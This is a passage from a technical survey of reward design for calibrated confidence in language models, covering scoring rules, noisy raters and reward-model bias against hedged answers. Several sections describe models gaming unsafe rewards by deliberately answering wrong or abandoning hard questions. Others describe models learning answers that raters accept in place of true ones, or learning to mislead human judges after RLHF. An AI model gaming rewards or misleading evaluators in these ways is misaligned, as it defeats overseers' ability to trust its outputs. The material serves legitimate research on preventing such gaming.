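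Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used the same formula on factual questions. Training cut the calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049 and raised accuracy slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Before training, 88.6% of the wrong answers were stated with more than 70% confidence, and afterwards 3.9% were.

Wu and colleagues got similar results on competition mathematics, where the reward cut the calibration error from 0.301 to 0.077 on the 2025 AIME problems without reducing accuracy. They then tested the model on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, and concluded that calibration transfers between subjects. The ranking did improve, from 56% to 70%. But the model got only 5.8% of these questions right and had a calibration error of 0.459, so its stated confidence must have averaged roughly 50%, which would badly mislead anyone who relied on it.

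### The cost in accuracy

Other groups found that RLCR reduces accuracy more than Damani and colleagues reported. On mathematics tests in *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026), RLCR scored 54.8% with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 56.9% for a binary reward. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the scores were 52.1% and 59.5%. With Qwen3-8B, the difference was only 0.6 points.

The formula may explain part of this. At a stated confidence of c, a right answer scores 2c more than a wrong one. Being right therefore adds only 0.1 points at 5% confidence and 1.9 points at 95%, while a binary reward always adds one point. So the model has the least incentive to solve the problems it expects to fail, which are also the ones it has the most to learn from.

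*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives another explanation. Right answers tend to carry higher stated confidence, so an update that makes them more common also raises average confidence. This worsens calibration if the model is already overconfident, so improving accuracy and improving calibration require opposite changes to the same parameters. Ma and colleagues therefore reward the reasoning and the confidence statement separately. Their method matched the accuracy of ordinary training on five mathematics benchmarks and beat RLCR by 4.3%.

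But their confidence reward is not proper. It penalizes the distance between c and a blend of the answer's own label and the group's share of right answers. If the two are weighted equally and 60% of the group's answers are right, the target is 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. A model that can't tell which of its answers are right does best by stating 0.8 every time. Using only the group's share would remove this bias, but right and wrong answers to the same question would then have the same target.

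A designer can keep the Brier score but separate it from the accuracy reward. Damani and colleagues started from the accuracy-trained model and applied the Brier score only to the text where the model analyses and states its confidence. This version avoided the collapse, with 62.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.08, but it was less well calibrated than RLCR.

Models that write their confidence as text may also use too few values. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, found that models trained on mathematics and code used only a handful, even with RLCR, so right and wrong answers often shared the same one. Damani and colleagues' model used the full range on HotpotQA, so this may depend on the task. Fan and colleagues instead compute the confidence from the relative probabilities of two reserved tokens, which can take any value. The developer must still decide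 how to show that value to the user.

### Which rewards a model can game

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which formulas make deliberate errors unprofitable. Let a right answer earn f(c) and a wrong one g(c), and write f′ and g′ for the rates at which they change with c. The reward is safe exactly when

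- c·f′(c) = −(1 − c)·g′(c) at every c, so that honest confidence is a best choice;
- f never falls and g never rises as c increases;
- f is at least as high as g when c is close to 0.

The proof starts from the expected reward under honest confidence, which is p·f(p) + (1 − p)·g(p). Its slope is f(p) − g(p), because the other terms cancel under the condition for honesty. This difference never decreases as p grows. So if it isn't negative near p = 0, it is never negative, and a more accurate answer never has a lower expected reward.

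Candidate rewards are easy to check against these conditions. At c = 0, the Brier score alone gives −1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it fails. RLCR gives 0 for both and just passes. Doubling the Brier part of RLCR lowers the reward for a right answer to −1, so that version fails too. The log score fails however many points the designer adds for being right, because ln c falls without limit as c approaches 0. Tan and colleagues also prove that every safe reward is a weighted average over abstention thresholds, apart from constants added for right and wrong answers.

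They then trained Qwen2.5-3B with safe and unsafe rewards. The table gives accuracy on HotpotQA questions from which they had removed two source paragraphs at random.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point for being right | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| The same plus the Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| The same plus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
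| The same plus the log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the doubled Brier score, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. The theory predicts this pattern. Under the doubled Brier score, an honest answer earns less than a deliberate error when p is below 0.5. Under the log version, the threshold is about 0.65. The charter, at 0.6, would be worth an honest attempt under the doubled Brier score but not under the log version.

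The gaming depended heavily on the data. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, both unsafe rewards drove accuracy to almost zero at every difficulty level. The doubled Brier score did hardly any harm on BigMath, and neither reward did any on the original HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues had tried the log version with their larger model and found 59.5% accuracy on HotpotQA, with no sign of gaming. They saw a collapse only in an artificial guessing game. They suspected that both the data and model size matter, and Tan and colleagues' results support the suspicion about data. A designer should check accuracy at each difficulty level, since average accuracy can rise during training while the model abandons the hardest questions.

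Some of this gaming looks like honesty. Tan and colleagues' model sometimes answered "Unknown", which the label counts as wrong, and gave confidence 0. A false date with confidence 0 gets the same reward. A designer who wanted the model to abstain below 0.5 confidence might still welcome the "Unknown" replies, but on DeepMath the model also gave up on easy problems, more than half of which it could otherwise solve.

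Tan and colleagues cut the log score's weight to about 0.19, which removes the incentive for deliberate errors as long as confidence stays above 1/203. With this weight, accuracy stayed close to that of the binary reward on all four question sets.

### Leaning towards over- or underconfidence

Every strictly proper rule gives the best expected score when the stated confidence c equals the probability p of being right, but the rules differ in how much they penalize other values of c. Under the Brier score, a model with p = 0.6 loses 0.04 points on average whether it states 0.4 or 0.8. Under the rule that gives c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong answer, it loses 0.038 by stating 0.4 and 0.077 by stating 0.8, so a model that cannot estimate p exactly would do better to err on the low side. Tan and colleagues also constructed rules that penalize underconfidence more, including one under which the model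 loses 0.028 by stating 0.4 and 0.020 by stating 0.8.

Across several models and question sets, training with rules that penalized overconfidence more heavily tended to produce less of it. The binary reward, which doesn't penalize overconfidence at all, produced the most. A medical product might reasonably use a rule that favors caution.

But caution came with lower accuracy on DeepMath. Under the rule with c + ln(1 − c), which meets all the conditions above, accuracy on easy problems was 33.1%, compared with 53.1% under the binary reward. Near zero confidence, this rule's reward for a correct answer is only about half of RLCR's, which may have given the model too little incentive to try. Meeting the conditions ensures that deliberate errors don't increase the reward, but doesn't guarantee that training will teach the model to answer correctly.

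### Doubt expressed in words

Most people would say "I think" and not "confidence 0.6". The simplest way to score such wording is to assign each phrase a number and apply the same formula. Suppose "it might have been" counts as 0.3, "I think it was" as 0.6 and a plain assertion as 0.95. RLCR's formula then gives these points:

| Wording | If right | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "It might have been 1358." | 0.51 | −0.09 |
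| "I think it was 1358." | 0.84 | −0.36 |
| "It was 1358." | 0.998 | −0.903 |

Since the penalty for stating c instead of p is (c − p)², the best phrase is the one with the number closest to p. The model should switch from "might" to "I think" at 0.45 and to a plain assertion at 0.775. This gives each phrase its own range, so the designer doesn't have to balance rewards and penalties by hand.

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes its numbers for probability words from a 2022 meta-analysis of how people interpret them. Its method estimates the model's confidence in a statement, adds a matching phrase and fine-tunes the model on the result. The survey of findings in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reports that this method makes hedges better calibrated. But the phrases match the model's confidence, so if the model is confident in a false date,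 the method trains it to state that date confidently.

People also read the same phrase differently. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reports substantial differences between individuals, although fine-tuning on hedged wording still improved calibration. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) gives each phrase a distribution of perceived confidence instead of one number, but the distributions come from a group of language models. If the table counts "I think" as 0.6 and a user takes it to mean 0.85, the model can score perfectly while the user trusts it too much.

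In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) scored a model's writing by what a reader comes to believe from it. The model writes a paragraph on a topic. A reader, which is another model during training, uses the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers to a related question. The writer's reward is the log of the probability that the reader gives to the true answer.

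This treats vagueness very differently from a score for c alone. Suppose the reader starts with ten equally likely years for the charter, all medieval, and takes every stated confidence at face value.

| What the model writes | Reader's probability for 1358 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| "It was 1358, with 60% confidence." | 0.60 | −1.55 |
| "It dates from the medieval period." | 0.10 | −2.30 |
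| "It was certainly 1358." | 0.99 | −2.73 |

The honest hedge earns the most because it gives the reader information without overstating its certainty. The vague reply earns the same as giving no answer. The bluff earns less than giving no answer, even though its date is right six times in ten. Giving a deliberately wrong year with confidence 0 gains little because it rules out only one of the ten candidates.

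Band and colleagues first taught Llama 2 7B to include statements of confidence. They sampled many paragraphs on each topic and had another model summarize them, stating its confidence in each claim based on how often the claim appeared. After reinforcement learning with the reader's score, the model was much better calibrated than versions trained for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. The improvement carried over to scientific questions and biographies.

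The reward still needs an answer key, and it calibrates the text for one reader. If that reader treats "certainly" as a figure of speech, the model would learn to use the word more freely. A reader model that can already answer the question could also credit a vague paragraph with information the paragraph lacks, so a designer should test how the reader model answers before it gets the text.

LACIE, another method from 2024, also rewards a speaker according to how confident a listener judges it to be. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares it with a simpler successor, which applies the Brier score directly to the probabilities the model assigns to each percentage it might state. With a Llama model, ConfTuner's average calibration error over five question sets was 0.108, compared with 0.239 for LACIE. The comparison used stated percentages, so it doesn't settle which method gives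 listeners better beliefs. When Li and colleagues asked for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence instead, ConfTuner still separated right from wrong answers better than the other methods, though slightly less well than it did with percentages.

Long answers raise a further problem because one label may have to cover many claims. Wu and colleagues had a model state its confidence in each step of a solution but scored only the final answer. Multiplying the confidences turns ten steps at 80% each into 11% overall, which can be about right for the whole solution even when every step is overconfident. Using the lowest confidence instead encouraged the model to identify its weakest step and improved calibration on individual steps.

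### When the labels are wrong

All of this assumed accurate labels. Now let the label say "right" with probability q, which may differ from p. The reward depends only on the label, so q takes the place of p in the average Brier score:

−q(1 − c)² − (1 − q)c² = −(c − q)² − q(1 − q)

The best stated confidence is now q. The same holds for every strictly proper rule, because such a rule gives the highest expected score for stating the true probability of the event it scores, and here that event is the answer receiving an approving label.

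Suppose a rater wrongly accepts 30% of false answers and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones. For the charter,

q = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66

so the model learns to say 66%. In general this rater gives q = 0.3 + 0.6p. A model trained on the rater's labels will state 30% confidence in an answer it has simply invented and only 90% in one it knows for certain. It is overconfident below p = 0.75 and underconfident above. The rater from the first section, who passes 80% of all plausible dates, would teach it to say 80% every time.

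A test that used the same labels would not reveal this problem, because the stated confidence would match the rate of approval. The problem can arise even with an answer key. Damani and colleagues marked HotpotQA answers by exact string match, which rejects correct answers that are worded differently, so their model learned to estimate its chance of matching the string. For mathematics, they kept only problems with numerical answers, partly because errors by the checking program had made training unstable. Tan and colleagues also list marking errors as a source of bias in the confidence their models learn.

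The added point for being right also becomes a point for winning the rater's approval. With RLCR's formula, the expected reward becomes q², where q is the probability that the rater approves the answer, so the model maximizes its reward by giving the answer most likely to be approved. If the rater's error rates are the same for every answer, that is still the answer most likely to be true. But if the rater accepts a plausible invention more often than an odd-sounding truth, the model learns to give the invention, and its stated confidence is a well-calibrated estimate of the chance that the rater will accept it.

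### Correcting for known error rates

A designer who knows the noisy labels' error rates can correct for them on average. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) replaces the original score with one that uses the noisy label but has the same average as a score based on the truth.

As before, let the rater pass right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. Let S₁ and S₀ be the points that a right and a wrong answer should earn at the stated confidence, and F₁ and F₀ the points to pay when the label says "right" and "wrong". The averages match if

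a·F₁ + (1 − a)·F₀ = S₁

b·F₁ + (1 − b)·F₀ = S₀

Solving these gives

F₁ = [(1 − b)·S₁ − (1 − a)·S₀] / (a − b)

F₀ = [a·S₀ − b·S₁] / (a − b)

At 60% confidence, RLCR's formula gives S₁ = 0.84 and S₀ = −0.36. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, the surrogate reward is 1.04 for a label of "right" and −0.96 for "wrong". If the charter dates from 1358, the model's average reward is 0.9 × 1.04 − 0.1 × 0.96 = 0.84, which equals S₁. Stating 60% is again the best choice.

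The correction makes the reward noisier. It multiplies the gap between the two possible rewards by 1/(a − b), which widens the gap from 1.2 to 2 points in this example and would widen it tenfold for a rater with a = 0.6 and b = 0.5. When a equals b, the label contains no information about the truth, and the formula divides by zero.

A developer could also train on the uncorrected labels and convert the stated confidence c afterwards with p = (c − b)/(a − b), which turns 0.66 back into 0.6. This is easy when the confidence is a number in a separate field, but harder when it is expressed as "I think" in the middle of a paragraph.

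Both corrections assume that the error rates are the same for all questions. Liu and Chen defend this as a reasonable approximation and report that it fits several sets of human judgements. The assumption is much less safe for a rater who can check only some answers. For instance, the AI rater that Jain and colleagues tested made far more errors on the sentences where it was least confident.

Suppose the rater still passes 90% of right answers but wrongly accepts 10% of false answers about well-known towns and 50% about obscure ones. If the two kinds of town are equally common, the average false-acceptance rate is 30%, and the designer uses the same correction as before. For a question with p = 0.6, the model then learns to state a confidence of 47% if the town is well known and 73% if it is obscure. For an invented answer, it learns to state 0% and 33%, respectively. The correction leaves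 the model overconfident about obscure towns, where the rater is least able to check answers, even though the average error rate is right.

Estimating separate rates for well-known and obscure towns would fix this example. But the designer would need answers about both kinds of town that are known to be true or false, and these are hardest to get for obscure towns. The rates could still differ within each group, for instance between round dates and odd ones. During training, a model that learns which false answers pass will also produce more of them, so b can rise after the designer has measured it.

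## Testing how a reward model treats hedged answers

Most designers start with an existing reward model. Raters' habits have determined how much a hedge such as "I think" raises or lowers an answer's score, and training may have exaggerated the effect. A designer should measure this effect before changing anything, because a fix that helps one reward model can make another worse.

### The paired audit

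The test needs questions with known answers, so suppose someone has confirmed at the archive that the charter dates from 1358. The designer writes four replies that differ only in the date and the hedge, and has the reward model score each one.

| Reply | Desired rank |
|---|---|
| "It was 1358." | 1 |
| "I think it was 1358, but I'm not sure." | 2 |
| "I think it was 1385, but I'm not sure." | 3 |
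| "It was 1385." | 4 |

This is OpenAI's 2024 ranking with "I don't know" left out. Ordinary comparison data is a poor substitute for matched replies because hedged answers tend to be wrong more often, as Sadi and colleagues found. A rater who rejects them may therefore be rejecting errors. Keeping the date the same across the replies rules out that explanation.

The scores also show when hedging pays. Let x be the number of points that a hedge costs a right answer, and y the number that it gains a wrong one, both averaged over many questions. If both are positive, then by the condition from the section on point values, a hedge beats a plain assertion when

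p < y/(x + y)

If y is negative while x is positive, hedging lowers the score whether the answer is right or wrong, so the model does best by never hedging.

Many studies report only how often a reward model prefers the hedged version of an answer. With this measure, a test needs separate rates for right and wrong answers. A fix that raises both rates by the same amount only makes the reward model favor hedging more in general. To make the reward track correctness, the fix has to raise the rate for wrong answers relative to the rate for right answers.

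A hedge also makes a reply longer, and some reward models have strong preferences about length. Scoring a version padded with neutral words, such as "Here is the answer to your question", shows how much of the score difference comes from length alone. The audit should use several phrasings of the hedge and report results for easy and hard questions separately. If a judge model compares two replies side by side, the audit should present each pair in both orders.

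### Evidence from 2024

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project on questions about capital cities, with replies phrased in 30 common ways. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average. Emphatic ones, such as "I'm certain it's", scored 0.82, and hedged ones −1.86.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 5.89 points means that a rater would choose the plain statement 99.7% of the time. The training data showed a much weaker preference. Zhou and colleagues examined four sets of comparisons behind the reward model and found hedges in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones. If that means about 45 wins against 55, the best-fitting gap would be about 0.2 points. The reward model seems to penalize hedging far more than its training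 data warrants, but the comparison is rough because short replies about capitals may not resemble the training texts.

Even the mild preference may have been partly justified, since these texts were not matched pairs and the hedged ones may have been worse. But the language models' behaviour is consistent with a penalty on hedging. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, the base models used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while the versions trained with RLHF used more expressions of certainty than hedges.

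*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on answer pairs from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, after adding a stated confidence score to each answer. Each answer appeared once with a random score from 7 to 10 and once with a random score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the high-confidence version, both for answers that RewardBench marks as better and for those it marks as worse. The effect was weaker, but still present, when no instruction asked for a confidence score. The reward models also chose the worse answer much more often when it had high confidence and the better answer had low confidence.

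Judge models can make the same mistake even when they are given the right answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that adds common hedges and expressions of certainty to existing answers. In one part, five judge models marked answers as right or wrong using a reference answer. The table gives the share of GPT-4's answers that two of the judges marked as right.

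| Judge | Right, plain | Right, hedged | Wrong, plain | Wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |

A hedge lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate by 19 points when the answer was right and by 6.5 points when it was wrong. With p = 0.6, the label probability q falls from 0.63 to 0.49 when the model adds a hedge. So if the reward is just GPT-4o's approval, "I think it was 1358" gets a lower reward than "It was 1358" at every value of p.

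Some of the added hedges read almost like refusals, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which may explain part of the effect. GPT-4-turbo was an exception and accepted slightly more right answers when they were hedged. Human judges, who also had a reference answer, barely reacted to the hedges. On 100 answers of the same kind, their accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. This suggests that people with an answer key can ignore a hedge, but the test didn't include judges without one.

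In EMBER's other part, the judge has no reference answer and must choose the right reply to an instruction from a right one and a wrong one. Hedging only the right reply lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 93.3% to 88.3% and Llama 3 8B's from 77.0% to 46.8%. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* separately compared two GPT models, with Llama 3 70B as the judge. The stronger model won 58.6% of the time when neither hedged, but 22.8% when hedges were added to its replies. A developer who used this judge to choose between the models would have picked the weaker one because of the hedges.

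### Five reward models in 2026

*One Bias After Another* ran nearly the full audit on five reward models and four sets of multiple-choice questions covering grade-school mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The hedged version of each answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

The five reward models chose the hedged version of a wrong answer over the plain one only 17% of the time, on average across models and question sets, and all five preferred the plain version overall. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, had the lowest rate, at 0.7% on mathematics. Models preferred the hedged version in only one of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

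The audit then compared a hedged right answer with a plain wrong one. Hedging the right answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with drops ranging from 9.4 to 30.6 points. (The main text prints "22.6%", but the figures for the individual models show that these are points.) Accuracy for Skywork-Llama-8B fell from about 73% to 46%, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

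Accuracy dropped least for the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had tested two years earlier. It picked the right answer only about half the time even without hedges, so it had less accuracy to lose. But it also had the mildest bias against hedges. It scored the plain version of a wrong answer above the hedged one 66% of the time, compared with 74% to 95% for the four newer models. The problem evidently persists in better reward models.

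These questions all have a clear right answer, and the reward models could answer many of them themselves. The audit therefore provides little evidence of how a reward model behaves on questions like the one about the charter, where it may be unable to tell which date is right.

### Why vague answers can still score well

Even if reward models penalize doubt, they can still favor vague answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having GPT-4o rewrite answers to 100 questions, mostly about research on language technology, as broad overviews that mention many aspects without explaining any. GPT-4o then rewrote each overview to be precise and concrete, going deeper into one aspect at roughly the same length. Four reward models scored the vague version higher about 61% of the time, much more often than the human judges preferred it. The reward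 models' choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs.

Both findings can hold because explicit hedges and vague overviews have little in common. A reward model can easily learn to penalize an explicit marker like "I'm not entirely sure", which a vague overview doesn't contain. The overview sounds confident and comprehensive, and its claims are too general to be clearly wrong. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may have penalized such claims less because they are harder to falsify. A rater who cannot check an answer would have even less reason to mark them down.

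The evidence that reward models favor vagueness is weaker than the evidence about hedges. The human judges were three of the researchers, because the questions needed expertise. They knew what the study was about, and they could judge whether a specific claim made sense, which an ordinary rater often cannot. Format may also explain some of the models' apparent preference for vague answers. The vague answer printed as an example is a list of headings, while its precise counterpart is continuous prose, and in a separate test the reward models preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time.

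The studies of hedges and of vagueness also used different questions and reward models, though both included Skywork models. A designer should test hedging and vagueness together by adding a fifth reply to the audit: "The charter dates from the medieval period, when many towns gained such rights." This reply should score below "I think it was 1358, but I'm not sure." If it scores higher, training would reward an unsure model for leaving out the date and sounding confident. A later section covers how to detect this during training.

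### Repairing the reward model with new pairs

One remedy is to change what raters are told, which the next section covers, but that requires collecting new comparisons. A designer can also repair an existing reward model or adjust its scores during training.

Leng and colleagues proposed a method of each kind, both for use with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The first, PPO-M, trains the reward model further on existing pairs of chosen and rejected answers. Each answer appears once with high and once with low stated confidence, and the loss is

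loss = −log σ(r_chosen,high − r_chosen,low) − log σ(r_rejected,low − r_rejected,high)

The first term trains the reward model to prefer high confidence in chosen answers, and the second trains it to prefer low confidence in rejected ones. A model that preferred low confidence in every answer would therefore satisfy only the second term.

PPO-M needs no answer key because it treats the answer the rater chose as correct, so it is only as reliable as the rater's judgement. If a rater without a source chose the false date 1385 over the correct date 1358, PPO-M would train the reward model to score the false date higher when it is stated with more confidence.

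The second method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence statement from the reply, has the reward model score the rest, and then computes

reward = s + 2(s − m)(c − 0.5)

where s is that score, m is a running average of recent scores, and c is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose m is 1. An answer with a score of 1.5 earns 1.9 at 90% confidence and 1.2 at 20%. An answer with a score of 0.5 earns 0.1 at 90% confidence and 0.8 at 20%.

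This rule is not proper because the reward is linear in c. The best stated confidence is always 0 if the model expects to score below the average, m, and 1 if it expects to score above it. The average is also a questionable threshold. Comparisons don't set a common zero across questions, so a right answer can score below m when all answers to its question score low, and the model then loses points for being confident about it.

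Leng and colleagues tested both methods on six question sets. The table gives averages for their Llama 3 8B model when it answered without explaining its reasoning. The ranking column again shows how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 54% | 0.41 | 55% |
| PPO-M | 54% | 0.37 | 56% |
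| PPO-C | 54% | 0.33 | 54% |

Calibration error fell, but the ranking hardly moved. The model's confidence was lower overall but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, PPO-C lowered the calibration error from 0.43 to 0.35, but the ranking fell from 54% to 49%, slightly worse than guessing. With a Mistral model, PPO-M lowered the average calibration error from 0.40 to 0.33, but the ranking fell from 54% to 52%.

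The repaired reward models help explain this. They preferred low confidence in rejected answers, as intended, but their preference for high confidence in chosen answers had weakened. Some results were better when the models explained their reasoning first. On grade-school mathematics, for instance, Mistral's ranking rose from 52% to 60% with PPO-M.

The same pairs worked better without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model directly on comparisons, and Leng and colleagues added the PPO-M pairs to its loss. They started from a Mistral model already trained with DPO. With reasoning, the model's average ranking over the six sets rose from 56% to 66%, and its calibration error fell from 0.33 to 0.18. Further DPO on the same answers without confidence scores reached 61% and 0.24, so about half of the improvement in ranking came from the extra training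 data. The rest is good evidence that such pairs can teach a model when to be confident. The improvement was much smaller with a separate reward model, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show why.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used counterfactual pairs to reduce a reward model's preference for vague answers. They took comparisons in which neither answer was vague, had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer as a vague overview, and trained the reward model to prefer the original chosen answer. In a version that also targeted length and jargon, the preference for vague answers fell from about 61% to 38.5%, and disagreement with the human judges fell by 17.9 points. Scores on RewardBench dropped by only about 0.9%.

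In all of these pairs, though, the vague answer loses, and it is always a rewritten version of an answer that had already lost. No pair has a general but true answer beating a specific false one. The reward model may simply have learned to score all vague answers lower. Its better agreement with the human judges doesn't rule this out, because they usually preferred the specific answer. For the charter, such a reward model might score "It was 1385" above "It dates from the medieval period", although only the second is true. A designer could guard against this by adding pairs in which the specific answer is wrong and the vague one wins.

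### Removing the hedging direction

*One Bias After Another* repairs the reward model without retraining it. A reward model turns each reply into a long list of numbers, its activations, and computes the score from the last set of these. The researchers recorded the activations for many answers with and without the hedge, averaged each group, and took the difference between the two averages. Scaled to length 1, this difference is the "hedging direction" d. They then replaced the activations h of every new reply with

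h − α(d·h)d

where d·h measures how far the activations point in the hedging direction, and α sets how much of that component to remove. With α = 1, all of it goes.

In most reward models, the score is a linear function of these activations. Fully removing the direction then gives the hedged and plain versions the same average score on the examples that defined it, because it deletes exactly the difference between their average activations. This removes the general penalty for hedging by construction, but it can make the reward track correctness only if the reward model already responds to a hedge differently depending on the answer and the general penalty was hiding this.

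The results suggest this was the case. The table shows how often the reward models preferred the hedged version of an answer to the unhedged one, averaged over all five models and four question sets. It splits right answers by whether the reward model ranked them above the wrong answer when neither was hedged.

| Answer | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and the reward model ranked it correctly | 8% | 35% |
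| Right, but the reward model ranked it wrongly | 19% | 60% |
| Wrong | 17% | 60% |

All three rates rose, which means that much of the change is a general shift in preference. But the gap between the rate for wrong answers and the rate for right answers that the reward model recognized also grew, from about 8 points to 25. A hedged right answer now beat a plain wrong one almost as often as a plain right answer did. Hedging lowered a right answer's win rate by at most 1.8 points for any of the models, and for two of them it raised the rate slightly.

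The researchers used the same hedging sentence to find the direction and to run this test, so the result may not carry over to other wordings. They checked this on 257 RewardBench 2 cases in which the repair had changed the preferred answer. GPT-5.1 rated how much uncertainty each answer expressed on a scale from 1 to 10. The newly preferred answers averaged 3.29, compared with 2.40 for the old ones. The repair therefore affects other kinds of hedging too, but these ratings don't show whether the newly preferred answers deserved to win. The repair did not lower average accuracy on RewardBench 2, which stayed at 70.1%.

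However, it can change the scale of the rewards. In one of the Skywork models, the average gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank from 20.2 points to 5.2. GRPO cancels out a uniform change of scale, but a designer who adds the score to other rewards would have to adjust the weights.

A related experiment shows why the audit has to come first. The researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence labels to answers and measured how strongly a reward model's preferred label correlated with correctness. They then removed the directions for these labels at different strengths.

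| Reward model | No removal | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

Full removal doubled the correlation for the first model but eliminated most of it for the other two, whose preferences for confidence labels had been more informative before removal. No single removal strength suits every reward model, so the designer needs questions with known answers to choose one.

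Even a well-tuned repair depends on how well the reward model can identify right answers. After the hedging direction was removed, the reward models preferred a hedge just as often on right answers they had failed to recognize as on wrong ones. If the model being trained has reliably learned that the charter dates from 1358 but the reward model has not, the repaired reward may still be higher for an answer that includes "I think".

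## Writing instructions for raters who cannot check the answer

Repairing a reward model changes how it scores a hedge, but adds no information about when the town received its charter. A designer who can afford new ratings can also change the raters' instructions. The designer could ask raters to judge answers by how correct they seem, favour hedged answers, mark "cannot tell", state a probability that the answer is right, look the answer up, or require that a hedge specify what is uncertain and why.

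If the instructions don't mention doubt, most raters judge an answer by how correct it seems. Suppose the model states the date in a fluent sentence that also names the ruler who granted the charter. The rater has no source but comes to believe the date is 80% likely to be right, when the true figure is 60%. The table uses the earlier point values of 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −2.

| Basis for the score | Plain assertion | Hedge | Higher score |
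|---|---|---|---|
| True probability, 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.1 | Hedge |
| Rater's belief, 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | Assertion |
| A verdict of "right" | 1 | 0.5 | Assertion |

A yes-or-no verdict can lead a rater who applies the ranking faithfully to reward the wrong reply, even when the rater's belief is accurate. A rater who correctly gives an answer a 60% chance of being right, but must choose between "right" and "wrong", will choose "right", and a reply that states the answer without hedging then gets full marks.

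### How confident wording changes the rater's belief

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether tone affects the errors raters notice. They gave five language models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious and uncertain, and asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors in the answers. The researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

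| Tone | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did in cautious answers, but less than a tenth as many in authoritative ones. The researchers knew the hypothesis. Their sample also had only about 60 answers per style, so the differences within the last column could be chance. These limitations are much less likely to explain the gap between the two columns.

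The instructions may also have favoured bluffing. They listed refusing a reasonable request as an error, but "a poor quality attempt" did not count as refusing. When a separate group rated overall quality, refusals lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A rater who scored this way would probably rate "I don't know" below an invented date.

Training can widen the gap between the rater's belief and the truth, because anything that raises that belief also raises the reward. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer, with the story in front of them, or ten minutes to judge each program. The table shows how often they approved wrong output.

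| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. But in a 2026 ICLR Blogposts article, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll traced much of the effect to apparent bugs. The reward model never saw the story, and the code cut the answering model's copy so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained the answer. When Fluri and colleagues switched to a newer model, gave it and the reward model the full story, and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but the stories still cut short, accuracy stayed near chance, although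 it no longer fell as the reward rose.

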